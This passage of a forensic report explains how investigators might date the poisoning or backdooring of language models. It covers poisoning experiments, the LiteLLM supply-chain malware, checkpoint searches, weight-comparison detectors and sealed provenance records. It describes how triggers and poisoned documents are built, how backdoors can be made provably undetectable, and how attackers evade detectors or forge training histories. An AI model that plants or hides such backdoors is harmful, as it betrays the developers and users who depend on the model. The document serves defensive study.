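None of these methods gives a date. Poison Forensics and GAS identify examples, while UTrace and FLForensics identify contributors. Shan and colleagues say that investigators would need to combine the results with logs of where the data came from. If a method identifies 40 files as the source and the laboratory's records show the first arrived on 6 February, the compromise began by 6 February. With UTrace, investigators would have to get the date from the identified contributor's deliveries. If that contributor sent data in February and again in May, the score doesn't show which delivery contained the poison.

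These experiments also differ greatly from work on a modern language model because they involved classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. The text experiments with UTrace, for example, used a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. A language model can produce almost any text and has far more training data. Rose and colleagues reduced the computing needed to calculate gradients at one checkpoint to roughly that of running the model once over all the data. By the usual rule of thumb, this is a third of the computing needed to train on the same data. Scoring a language model's whole dataset at ten checkpoints would then take more than three times as much computing as the original training run. An investigator would probably have to shortlist data first with a method that needs less computing, such as searching for suspicious strings or sources.

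### Searching for 250 documents

The figure of 250 malicious documents mentioned earlier comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

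The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It failed with 100. The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. They also varied when the model saw the poison during training.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training used on commercial models. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. The backdoor in the invented case, which makes a model write insecure code, might therefore need more than 250 documents. But the 250-document result still makes it hard to dismiss suspicious files just because there are few of them.

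#### Reading samples and using filters

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the clean documents were about as long, there were some 155 million of them, and about one document in 620,000 was poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding a poisoned one. They would have to read about 430,000 for a 50% chance.

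Automatic tracing is also difficult at this scale, even with a very accurate method. In one of Shan and colleagues' tests, 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, and the reported results imply that the method wrongly flagged about 25 of the 45,000 clean ones. At the same error rate, a search of 155 million documents would wrongly flag about 85,000 and correctly flag at most 250. The rate might well be different for text, but finding 250 documents in a language model's data requires a far more accurate method than finding 5,000 images in a small dataset.

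The search is much easier if investigators know the trigger. Every poisoned document in the main experiments contained it, so a text search would have found all 250. In the invented case, the engineer has the odd string and can search for it in whatever data the laboratory kept. Finding nothing would not prove that the data was clean. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a hidden response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

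#### What the number means for the date

A small number of poisoned files is not evidence that the attack was brief or that it failed. One person could put 250 documents online in an afternoon, but the laboratory may have collected them over several months. Suppose it collected 90 in January, 80 in February and 100 in March. The compromise began in January, when the first poisoned document arrived. But if this backdoor needs about as many documents as the one Souly and colleagues tested, a model trained on the January data alone probably wouldn't have had it, because 100 documents were too few in their experiments. The February total of 170 falls between the numbers they tested, so their results don't show whether a model trained at that point would have been affected. The 270 documents collected by the end of March would have been enough.

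If someone tested a model from January and found no backdoor, the clean result would therefore not prove that the January data was clean.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Intruders can also attack the software that prepares the data and trains the model. Developers build much of this software from free packages that outsiders maintain, and a malicious update to one package can reach thousands of companies within hours. These attacks can be easier to date than the poisoning of web pages, because public repositories record when each version came out.

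LiteLLM is a package that lets programs use AI models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The malware collected passwords and access keys, including keys to cloud storage. The reports don't describe any changes to models or training data, but the stolen keys could have given the attackers access to storage where companies keep weights and datasets.

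#### When users were exposed

The start of the exposure is well documented. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives 10:39 UTC for the first malicious version, and *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, by FutureSearch, which first reported the malware publicly, gives 10:52:19 for the second. Nobody can have installed either version from PyPI before its listed time. LiteLLM also compared its earlier releases with its source code and found no malware in them. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that an outside firm reviewed the last 20 versions and agreed.

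Sources agree less about when the exposure ended. LiteLLM wrote that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, which appeared a day after the attack, gives 46 minutes, ending at 11:25. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which would put the end at about 13:11 if the count starts with the first version.

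The longer period is almost certainly right. PyPI carried out the quarantine itself, and FutureSearch's own log shows an engineer downloading the malicious package at 11:58 to check that it was still there. The engineer emailed PyPI's security team in the same minute. PyPI says the first report arrived one hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58. A company that relied on the 40-minute figure would wrongly conclude that an installation at noon was safe.

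PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Computers keep copies of downloaded packages, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) advised users to clear them so that the malware would not come back. The quarantine time is therefore the latest possible time for a download from PyPI, but not for an installation, because a server could have installed a stored copy the following week.

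In August, the security company Corgea (2026) described a reconstruction that put the number of exposed pipelines at roughly 434,000. This is more than three times PyPI's figure, so it can't be a count of separate downloads from PyPI. Exposure also does not prove that the malware ran.

#### Dating the compromise of one company

Public release times show when a company could have been affected, but investigators need the company's own records to determine whether and when it was. Many projects never installed the malicious versions because they had pinned LiteLLM to a specific version, but FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 packages depending on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version.

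The start date of the compromise also depends on which version was installed. The second version ran whenever Python started, including during installation, so the installation time is a good estimate of when the compromise began. A FutureSearch engineer's laptop downloaded this version at 10:58:37. By 11:07 the malware was trying to install a permanent backdoor, and at 11:09 the engineer forced the laptop to restart. The first version ran only when a program loaded one particular component. If a program first loaded that component two days after installation, the malware could not have stolen anything during those two days.

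FutureSearch noticed the attack because a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes were running and the laptop nearly stopped working. Without this mistake, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Even months later, investigators could have found the earliest possible date of the compromise, because the release times would still have been on record.

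A stolen password can also connect this attack to a much later one. Suppose the malware took a laboratory's cloud password on 24 March and someone used it in September to alter training data. By the test of dependence used earlier, the compromise began on 24 March, because the intruder took the password from the laboratory's own systems. If the laboratory's logs show nothing suspicious before the September login, the installation record would move the start date back by more than five months. The investigator would still need evidence that the password came from this theft and not from another leak.

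#### When the attackers got into LiteLLM

LiteLLM was compromised before its users were. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, explain that its release system automatically used the latest version of Trivy, a security scanner. A malicious version of Trivy apparently read the password-like token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, attackers released this version on 19 March, after someone had stolen a token from Trivy's developers in late February. The theft from LiteLLM therefore happened between 19 March and 10:39 on 24 March. The log of the first scan with the malicious version could narrow that window to minutes.

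Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* reports that on 23 March the attackers registered models.litellm.cloud, where the second version sent stolen data. They were evidently planning to use LiteLLM's name by then and may already have had the token. But they could have obtained the token the next morning, so the registration doesn't change the late limit.

The February theft happened at another organisation, so it does not make LiteLLM's compromise start in February.

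#### Searching old build logs

LiteLLM published a volunteer's scripts that search a company's build logs for the malicious versions. The scripts look for jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC, and come with instructions to adjust this window to cover 24 March. An investigator who changed only the date would miss the last 27 minutes before PyPI's quarantine and any later installation from a stored copy.

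The scripts also treat a log they can't retrieve as containing no match. If a company ran them months later, after its build logs had expired, the scripts could report no matches. The investigator would have to check separately how many of the logs from March still existed.

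## Dating tampering from the model and its checkpoints

A company whose build logs have expired still has the model, but each training step overwrites the previous weights without recording when it happened. In the invented case, typing the odd string and getting insecure code shows that the model has a backdoor, but not when it was added. The model would behave the same way whether someone altered its training files in May or swapped the model file on the server in September. To date the tampering, investigators have to compare the model with copies whose dates they know.

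A trained model keeps faint traces of the order in which it learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. Each set covered different people, under made-up names so the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a prompt. The classifier could tell names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for names left out of the classifier's training.

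An investigator could try to use this method to find out whether a model learned its trigger early or late, though even a perfect reading would give only the order of training, not dates. The traces also fade and shift. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Repeating one set at the end moved it to the most recent position, and training longer on a set also made it look more recent. A trigger that appeared in both the first and last months of training would therefore probably look like a late addition.

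The evidence from pre-training is weaker still. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of models with public checkpoints and a fixed training order, reported that the order had little effect on which passages the models memorised. Kuditipudi and colleagues later detected the order in models from the same family, but only by pooling many examples, because individual ones are too noisy. Pooling can identify a stolen model, but it would not date a single poisoned document.

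### Searching the checkpoints

Suppose the laboratory saved 64 checkpoints, and the last one, the finished model, has the backdoor. Any of the 64 could be the first affected one. The investigator loads number 32, gives it prompts containing the trigger and looks for insecure code. If the backdoor is there, the first affected checkpoint is between 1 and 32; otherwise it is between 33 and 64. The investigator then tests the middle of the remaining group, and repeats this until one candidate is left. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 64 checkpoints need six tests, because 2⁶ is 64, and a thousand need ten.

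| Test | Checkpoint | Result | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Clean | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | Backdoor | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | Clean | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | Backdoor | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | Backdoor | 41–42 |
| 6 | 41 | Backdoor | 41 |

In this example, the backdoor became detectable between checkpoints 40 and 41. If the laboratory logged saving them on 8 and 9 May, the interval is one day. If checkpoint 1 already had the backdoor, the search would give only the latest possible date for the tampering, since the backdoor could have come with the base model.

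The interval of 8 to 9 May dates the change in the weights, but the compromise may have started much earlier. In the invented case, the intruder edited the files in April and the laboratory trained on them in May. The model may also show no effect until it has been trained on a good deal of poisoned data, as in the 250-document experiments by Souly and colleagues, so a clean checkpoint doesn't give an earliest date for tampering with the data. It can give one for a direct edit to the weights, because that takes effect at once.

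The search also fails if the investigator doesn't know the trigger, because an affected checkpoint will then look clean. It can't be trusted if the checkpoints aren't authentic, since an intruder with access to the archive could have planted the backdoor in older copies too, or replaced affected files with clean ones. To prove that a checkpoint is genuine, a company must rely mostly on records it sealed in advance.

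The least obvious assumption behind binary search is that the behaviour persists once the model has learned it. Suppose poisoned data creates a backdoor at checkpoint 10, clean training removes it by checkpoint 20, and a second delivery of poisoned data restores it at checkpoint 41. The first test, on checkpoint 32, finds no backdoor, so the investigator never tests anything earlier. All six test results are accurate, but they date the backdoor 31 checkpoints too late. As with backups, testing every copy is safer. Running some prompts through 64 saved models takes very little compute compared with training them, so binary search is mainly worth using when there are thousands of checkpoints or each test is slow.

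Sometimes investigators have a suspicious document but no trigger. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring when a given example entered or left the training data of a model that its developer keeps updating. The researchers show the example to each version and record the model's confidence in its answers. A small neural network then processes the whole sequence, forwards and backwards, and marks the likely points of entry and exit. This matters because methods that compare only two neighbouring versions can produce impossible histories, in which a developer removes an example before adding it.

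Fu and colleagues present this as an attack on privacy, but an investigator could use it on old checkpoints. It allows for examples that are removed and later added back. However, neither this method nor the checkpoint search can detect a change made and undone between one version and the next. If an intruder swaps the model file on Tuesday and restores it on Thursday, copies saved every Sunday will all be clean.

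#### How missed backdoors shift the date

Suppose each test misses a real backdoor 10% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the first checkpoint has the backdoor, all six tests are run on affected checkpoints, and the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. In the example above, only four of the six tested checkpoints were affected, so the chance is about 66%. If the backdoor is equally likely to have appeared at any of the 64 checkpoints, the average chance is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

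All of these mistakes make the date too late, because a missed backdoor sends the search towards later checkpoints. A miss on the first test can cause the largest error. If the backdoor was there from checkpoint 1 and the test on checkpoint 32 misses it, the earliest result the search can give is checkpoint 33. In a dispute over a sale, such errors would tend to help the seller.

Repeating the tests helps a lot if the misses are independent. With three attempts at each checkpoint, counting it as affected if any attempt succeeds, the miss rate falls to 0.1%, and six results in a row are right 99.4% of the time. But if the backdoor is still weak at a checkpoint, all three attempts may well miss it for the same reason. Extra attempts also create more chances of a false alarm, which would usually make the date too early. If the parties only want to know whether the backdoor existed before the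 sale, they can skip the search and test the last copy saved before closing as thoroughly as their resources allow.

A 10% miss rate may be optimistic when nobody knows the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors by editing weights, reports how well AI auditors recognised such edits without a clean copy for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly recognised 96 of 103 unedited checkpoints but called 47 of 114 edited ones clean, a miss rate of 41%. At that rate, all six tests on affected copies would be right only about 4% of the time. A purpose-built detector caught 91% of the edited checkpoints in its test set and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. All the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models, so the rates could be quite different for another model or another kind of tampering.

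### TRACE: measuring a change in the weights

Investigators can also compare the weights directly, without running the model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced one such method, called TRACE. It estimates from the weights how strongly supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model on example answers, taught the model to comply with harmful requests.

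It starts from the update, the difference between the weights of the suspect model, *W*, and those of a trusted base model, *W*₀:

Δ*W* = *W* − *W*₀

Each update Δ*W*, written out as one long list of numbers, is a point in a high-dimensional space. Bao and colleagues created two reference points in that space by fine-tuning each copy of the base model on one kind of data: harmful answers, refusals, or ordinary chat, mathematics and code. They did up to 16 training runs for each kind. The harmful reference point, *μ*_C, is the average update from the harmful runs. The non-harmful reference point, *μ*_N, is the midpoint between the average update from the refusal runs and the average update from the ordinary runs.

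To score a suspect model, TRACE looks for the mixture of the two reference points that comes closest to its update. It chooses two numbers, *γ*_C and *γ*_N, neither of them negative, to make the distance between Δ*W* and *γ*_C*μ*_C + *γ*_N*μ*_N as small as possible. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is:

*s*_H = *γ*_C / (*γ*_C + *γ*_N)

If the best fit is *γ*_C = 0.2 and *γ*_N = 0.6, the score is 0.25. The score only describes where the update lies relative to the reference points, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful.

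In the main experiment, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 19 mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples, ten times each, producing 760 checkpoints. The rank correlation between the share of harmful examples and the TRACE score ranged from 0.986 to 0.992, where 1 means a perfect ordering. They also trained pairs of models on the same harmful questions, one with compliant answers and one with refusals. The compliant models scored higher, so TRACE was not responding only to the presence of harmful questions.

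#### Using TRACE for dating

TRACE could plausibly help date tampering, though Bao and colleagues did not test it for this purpose. An investigator could score every checkpoint saved during fine-tuning against the same base model and look for the point where the score starts to rise. This wouldn't require any particular prompt, and a gradual rise might be visible before the model's behaviour changed noticeably.

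In one control experiment, researchers tracked TRACE scores from step 10 to step 200 in models trained on refusals or ordinary data, as the weights moved steadily further from the base. The score stayed flat or fell in six of the eight combinations of model and data, so a clear rise would be somewhat unusual in a clean run, but it drifted upwards in the other two. Changes in the learning rate or the length of training also shifted the scale of the scores, so a sudden jump could result from a change in settings. And because the update covers everything since the base model, a little harmful data at the end of a long fine-tuning run might barely affect the score. For now, TRACE seems better suited to choosing which checkpoints to examine closely than to fixing a date.

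TRACE also requires a trusted base model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that there may be no checkpoint known to be clean. If the base already contains the tampering, the subtraction removes it from the update, and the suspect model will look cleaner than it is.

The results for backdoors are much weaker. Bao and colleagues planted one that produced toxic answers to a trigger word, and measured how well TRACE separated affected checkpoints from clean ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen affected checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original version of TRACE got 0.232, so it usually ranked the backdoored model as less harmful than the clean one. Adding a third reference point, built from 24 training runs with the same backdoor, raised the average to 0.721,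 with 0.990 for the Qwen model but only 0.563 for OLMo. With eight runs or fewer, the average was no higher than about 0.35.

An investigator will rarely have 24 examples of the attack. In the invented case, the engineer knows the trigger and the resulting behaviour and could perhaps create them, but it would be simpler to type the trigger into the old checkpoints.

### Other comparisons with a trusted copy

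In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) also compare a fine-tuned model with its base. They extract the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then check whether a prompt pushes the model's activations unusually far along one of them. In nine backdoor setups, this method flagged 93% to 100% of the answers to prompts with a trigger and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. Without the base model, results ranged from perfect to nearly random.

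The method needs somebody to use the trigger, so it can't find a backdoor in a model that nobody is running. But if a company kept its users' prompts, investigators could rerun them through the model and look for the earliest one that raises an alarm. This would help date the first harmful use, which is a different event from the tampering. Bao and colleagues tried an adapted version on their backdoored checkpoints and got an AUROC of only 0.456. That isn't a fair measure of the original method, because they applied it to different parts of the network and used it to judge whole models instead of individual prompts.

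Investigators can sometimes recover part of an unknown trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the way a model's early layers process each token in its vocabulary. The raw measurements are of little use because they mostly reflect the base model. They had a correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base. Khilar therefore calculates how far each token's value is from its average in a handful of clean fine-tunes and picks the most unusual token. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, this token was part of the trigger.

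An investigator who knows part of the trigger could guess the rest and return to the checkpoint search. However, the two models have well under a billion parameters, and Khilar found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Finding no unusual token is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean.

*BackFlush* (2026) proposes a test that does not require the original trigger. It relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns a second one faster. The investigator invents a new trigger and compares the errors that the suspect model and a clean model make on examples containing it. A noticeably smaller error in the suspect model suggests that it already has a backdoor. To test a series of checkpoints, an investigator would presumably need a clean model from the same stage of training for each one, which few companies would have.

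#### Repeating part of the training

If the laboratory kept its data order and settings, investigators can load a checkpoint, say checkpoint 40, repeat the recorded training and compare the result with the saved checkpoint 41. A large difference suggests an unrecorded change, such as a direct edit to the weights. Investigators don't need to know a backdoor's trigger to run this test. But if someone poisoned the recorded data, repeating the training will reproduce the backdoor and the two checkpoints will match.

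*PoTS* (2025) describes a similar check, Proof-of-Training-Steps, that an auditor runs during training. Honest training runs differ slightly from one another, so the auditor first measures this variation and investigates only larger differences. This could catch tampering close to the step where it begins. After training, investigators could rerun only the training intervals that look suspicious.

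The weights alone may not be enough to show that one checkpoint came from the previous one by honest training. Souly and colleagues could resume training a Pythia model because its developers had published the code and the saved state of the optimiser, the part of the training software that uses information from earlier steps to calculate the next adjustment. A laboratory that deletes these files to save space can still test its old checkpoints, but will find it harder to show that they are linked by honest training.

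### Why a weak backdoor isn't necessarily an old one

The October 2025 poisoning study by Souly and colleagues suggests that a single measurement of a backdoor's strength won't give its age, because backdoors fade at different rates. Besides running the experiments with 250 documents, they trained a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger for a series of tests.

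They first tested whether the timing of the poisoning matters. They took checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 training batches, and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned examples, using the same learning rate each time. The attack worked at all three points, with a high success rate after only four batches. With each checkpoint's original learning rate, the attack needed about as many poisoned batches, although the results at the earliest checkpoint were more erratic. Investigators can therefore learn little from a backdoor's initial strength about how far training had got when the model was poisoned.

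Souly and colleagues then continued training on clean data. After five poisoned batches near the end of the run, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop took longer than the one before. In other tests, they varied how much poison each batch contained and how often poisoned batches appeared. These backdoors all started with almost perfect success, but one weakened faster than another at first and was still the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three such comparisons, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

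Suppose an investigator finds that a backdoor works 40% of the time. It may have worked every time in February and faded since, or the model may have learned it last week from too few examples. To tell which, the investigator would have to know how strong the backdoor was at the start and how the poison was mixed with clean data, and anyone who knew that would probably also know the date.

Timing had more effect during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. When all the poison came first, training on many clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. When it came last, 100 poisoned examples worked well at a constant learning rate. But the attack failed when the learning rate shrank towards the end, as it does in many real training runs, because the model was by then hardly changing. A weak backdoor is therefore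 hard to date, because it may be an old one that has faded or a recent one that the model never fully learned.

Later safety training can hide a backdoor almost completely. Souly and colleagues simulated such training by teaching the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor's success rate fell nearly to zero. They targeted the backdoor's behaviour directly, so ordinary safety training may have less effect. Still, checkpoints from before the safety training are worth testing even when the released model seems clean.

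Souly and colleagues found that just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too, and that training on clean data quickly made the backdoor more selective. A backdoor that responds to similar phrases may therefore be recent. They did not try to use this for dating, and an attacker could presumably make the backdoor selective from the start by including similar phrases with normal answers in the poisoned data.

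### Backdoors that no examination can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor need not leave anything to find, contrary to what has been assumed so far. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. Their two main theorems differ in what the bank can examine.

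In the first theorem, the bank can only give the model inputs and look at the answers. The result holds for any training method, provided that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The attacker makes the model check part of each input for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the signature is valid, the attacker chooses the answer. Otherwise, the model answers normally. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can find an input on which the altered model and the original differ.

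A checkpoint search with invented prompts would find nothing. A search could still succeed if the bank had kept a fraudulent application that worked, because that application should also work on every earlier copy containing the check. Goldwasser and colleagues also did not try to hide the check from someone who reads the weights.

The second theorem covers an investigator who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much simpler kind of model, a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, then no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an untampered one. "Efficient" means that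 the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another type of one-layer network, under a different assumption.

The second theorem doesn't apply directly to modern language models, because they have many layers and training changes nearly all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues called it a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They did show that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training doesn't change it. A backdoor in that network would never fade, but engineers would probably notice that the model had stopped learning.

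Khilar reviews later proofs that extend undetectability to larger image models and to a class of deeper networks. For the deeper networks, the result holds even against an investigator with unlimited computing power. Khilar notes that all these proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights. That assumption fits a dishonest supplier, or an intruder who swaps the model file, better than someone who poisons a web page.

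Even where these theorems rule out recognising a backdoor, investigators can often date the tampering by comparing the model with a trusted earlier copy. Suppose a company has a trusted copy from 1 June, and the file on its server on 1 September doesn't match it, although nobody has trained or converted the model in between. Someone must have changed the file during those three months, even if no test can show what the change does. If the company did train the model over the summer, investigators could repeat that training from the June copy and compare the result with the September file, as long as the company kept the necessary records.

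However, the copy has to be older than the tampering. In the second construction, the attacker tampers with the random numbers before a trained model exists to save. Every checkpoint then contains the backdoor, so comparing them does not reveal it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that the client supply the random numbers. A bank that had done so and kept a record of them could check whether the company used them.

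## Records sealed in advance

An earlier copy of a model can date tampering only if both sides accept that the copy is genuine. In the invented case, the seller could produce a clean checkpoint labelled "May" and the buyer a backdoored one with the same label, and either of them could have made theirs in December. A laboratory can prevent this by hashing its files before any dispute arises and giving the hashes to an outsider who records the time. A file that still has the same hash years later hasn't changed since.

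### How to seal a dataset or a model

The laboratory first computes a hash of every dataset file and checkpoint. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 32 bytes long whether the file contains one page or 2 terabytes. The laboratory then combines the hashes in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. With four files, it hashes the first two hashes together, then the other two, and finally the two results. If *H* is the hash function and ∘ means writing one value after another, the steps are:

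*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ∘ *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ∘ *h*₄)

top value = *H*(*h*₁₂ ∘ *h*₃₄)

Changing one character in any file changes the top value, so the laboratory only has to seal that value. It can also prove that one file was included without showing the others. To prove this for the third file, it hands over that file, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂, and anyone can recompute the top value. In a tree of a million files, the proof takes 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

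Next, the laboratory signs the top value with its private key. The signature identifies the key that sealed the files, but it doesn't reliably show when they were sealed, because the date comes from the signer's own computer. Stokes, England and Kane (2021) point out in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* that a dishonest signer can set the computer's clock to any time. The last step therefore involves an outsider, either a timestamp service or a public log.

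Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) defined the usual standard for timestamp services, RFC 3161, in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The service receives only a hash, which reveals nothing about the model. It returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The token proves that the hashed data existed by that time, but not when it was created. It also doesn't identify the requester, so the laboratory should sign first and then get a timestamp on the signature.

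Tokens can include the accuracy of their time. If two services are each accurate to within a minute and their tokens are 90 seconds apart, nobody can be sure which came first, because the two errors could add up to 120 seconds. This would matter only for events close together, such as a laboratory sealing its model minutes before a sale closed.

People can add entries to a public append-only log but can't remove any without being noticed. Such logs usually have hash trees of their own, so if an operator altered an old entry, the tree's top value would no longer match the copies other people had saved.

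The laboratory still has to keep the files, since nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash.

### Two seals and one file on a server

Suppose a laboratory seals its current weights on 1 March, trains the model further, and seals the new weights on 1 April. On 1 September, an investigator hashes the file on the public server and finds that the hash matches the March seal, not the April one.

The file on the server is therefore an exact copy of the March weights, so it contains no edits made after 1 March. If it has a backdoor, someone planted it by then.

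It would be tempting to conclude that someone replaced the file between 1 March and 1 April, because it matches the first seal and not the second. But the seals record which weights existed, not which ones the server was running. To date a replacement, the investigator needs other records:

| What else the investigator knows | What follows about the replacement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Perhaps there wasn't one, and the server never received the April version |
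| The server's file matched the April seal on 5 April | Someone put the March version back between 5 April and 1 September |
| It still matched the April seal on 20 June | Someone put the March version back between 20 June and 1 September |

Even a proven replacement may not be an attack. An intruder might restore an old version because it has a weakness that the April training removed, but an engineer might do the same because the April version kept crashing.

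If the file matched neither seal, the investigator couldn't say that someone made it after 1 April, because it might be an unsealed version from January. The simplest remedy is for the laboratory to hash the file on each server every day and include those hashes in its seals. The investigator could then date a replacement to a one-day interval, provided it was still in place at the next check.

A seal from late May would settle much of the dispute between the buyer and the seller. If the sealed checkpoint writes insecure code when someone types the unusual string, the backdoor was there before the June sale, and the buyer can't have forged the checkpoint afterwards.

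### From VAMP to model signing

Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft built an early system of this kind, called VAMP, by adapting a system that authenticates photographs and videos. VAMP gives every dataset, piece of training software and model a manifest, a signed description that contains its hashes. It can hash each chunk of a large dataset separately, so an investigator can tell which chunk changed. The manifest of a fine-tuned model points to the model and data it came from. A ledger preserves the order in which people published the manifests, even if some of their clocks were wrong.

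The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has since produced a more widely backed method. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the file format in June. One signature covers a list of hashes for all the files in a release, which can include weights, settings and datasets.

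Developers can sign models with their own keys or through Sigstore, a public signing service. A company that uses its own key has no independent evidence of the date unless it also gets a timestamp. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer gets a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model, and that anyone can check the log entry after the certificate expires. The log also helps a company notice if a rogue employee signs a model in its name, if someone there reads the log.

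Adoption seems to be at an early stage. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that two large model libraries, NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, are adopting the format, but this doesn't show how many models are signed. The October 2025 version of the software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version. Training data is further behind. OpenSSF still planned to add details of data sources to the format, and Sharif objects in an internet standards proposal that Sigstore signs finished model files without covering where their training data came from.

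Governments have paid more attention to the data. In May 2025, the NSA and other security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. It recommends that developers sign each dataset when it arrives and that whoever changes the data later sign the new version, using signatures that quantum computers can't forge. It also recommends that a signed, append-only database hold the data, and that developers check its certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

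If the laboratory in the invented case had followed this advice, the April edit would have had either no valid signature, which should have stopped the May training run, or the signature of the employee whose account the intruder used. The employee's signature would have identified the wrong person, but investigators would have had a record of the edit.

The agencies acknowledge that developers may need to delete old data, which conflicts with the practice of never removing anything. A hash tree eases this conflict because the laboratory can delete a file and keep its hash. But nobody could then test whether the deleted file was poisoned unless someone found another copy.

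### Checking that the data produced the weights

Seals can show that a laboratory had a certain dataset in April and a certain model in May, but not that the model came from the dataset, since an intruder might have edited the weights directly. Proof-of-learning addresses this gap, though Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) mainly to help developers show that a model was theirs. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records which examples the model saw, their hashes and the training settings. A checker can then repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and compare the results, as described earlier.

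The storage cost can be high. If a developer goes through the data *E* times, with *S* steps each time, and each checkpoint has size |*W*|, the saved weights take up:

(*E* × *S* ÷ *k*) × |*W*|

Saving a 2-terabyte model every 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step training run takes 200 terabytes, and saving it every 100 steps takes 2 petabytes. Hashes of the 1,000 checkpoints in the second case would add only 32 kilobytes.

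#### Attacks on proof-of-learning

Honest repetitions of the same training vary slightly, so the checker can't demand an exact match, and attackers can exploit this tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented an early attack in which someone who has only the final weights invents a training history for them. The attacker can add slight noise to the training examples so that each step moves the weights in the desired direction, or start from supposedly random weights that are already close to the final ones.

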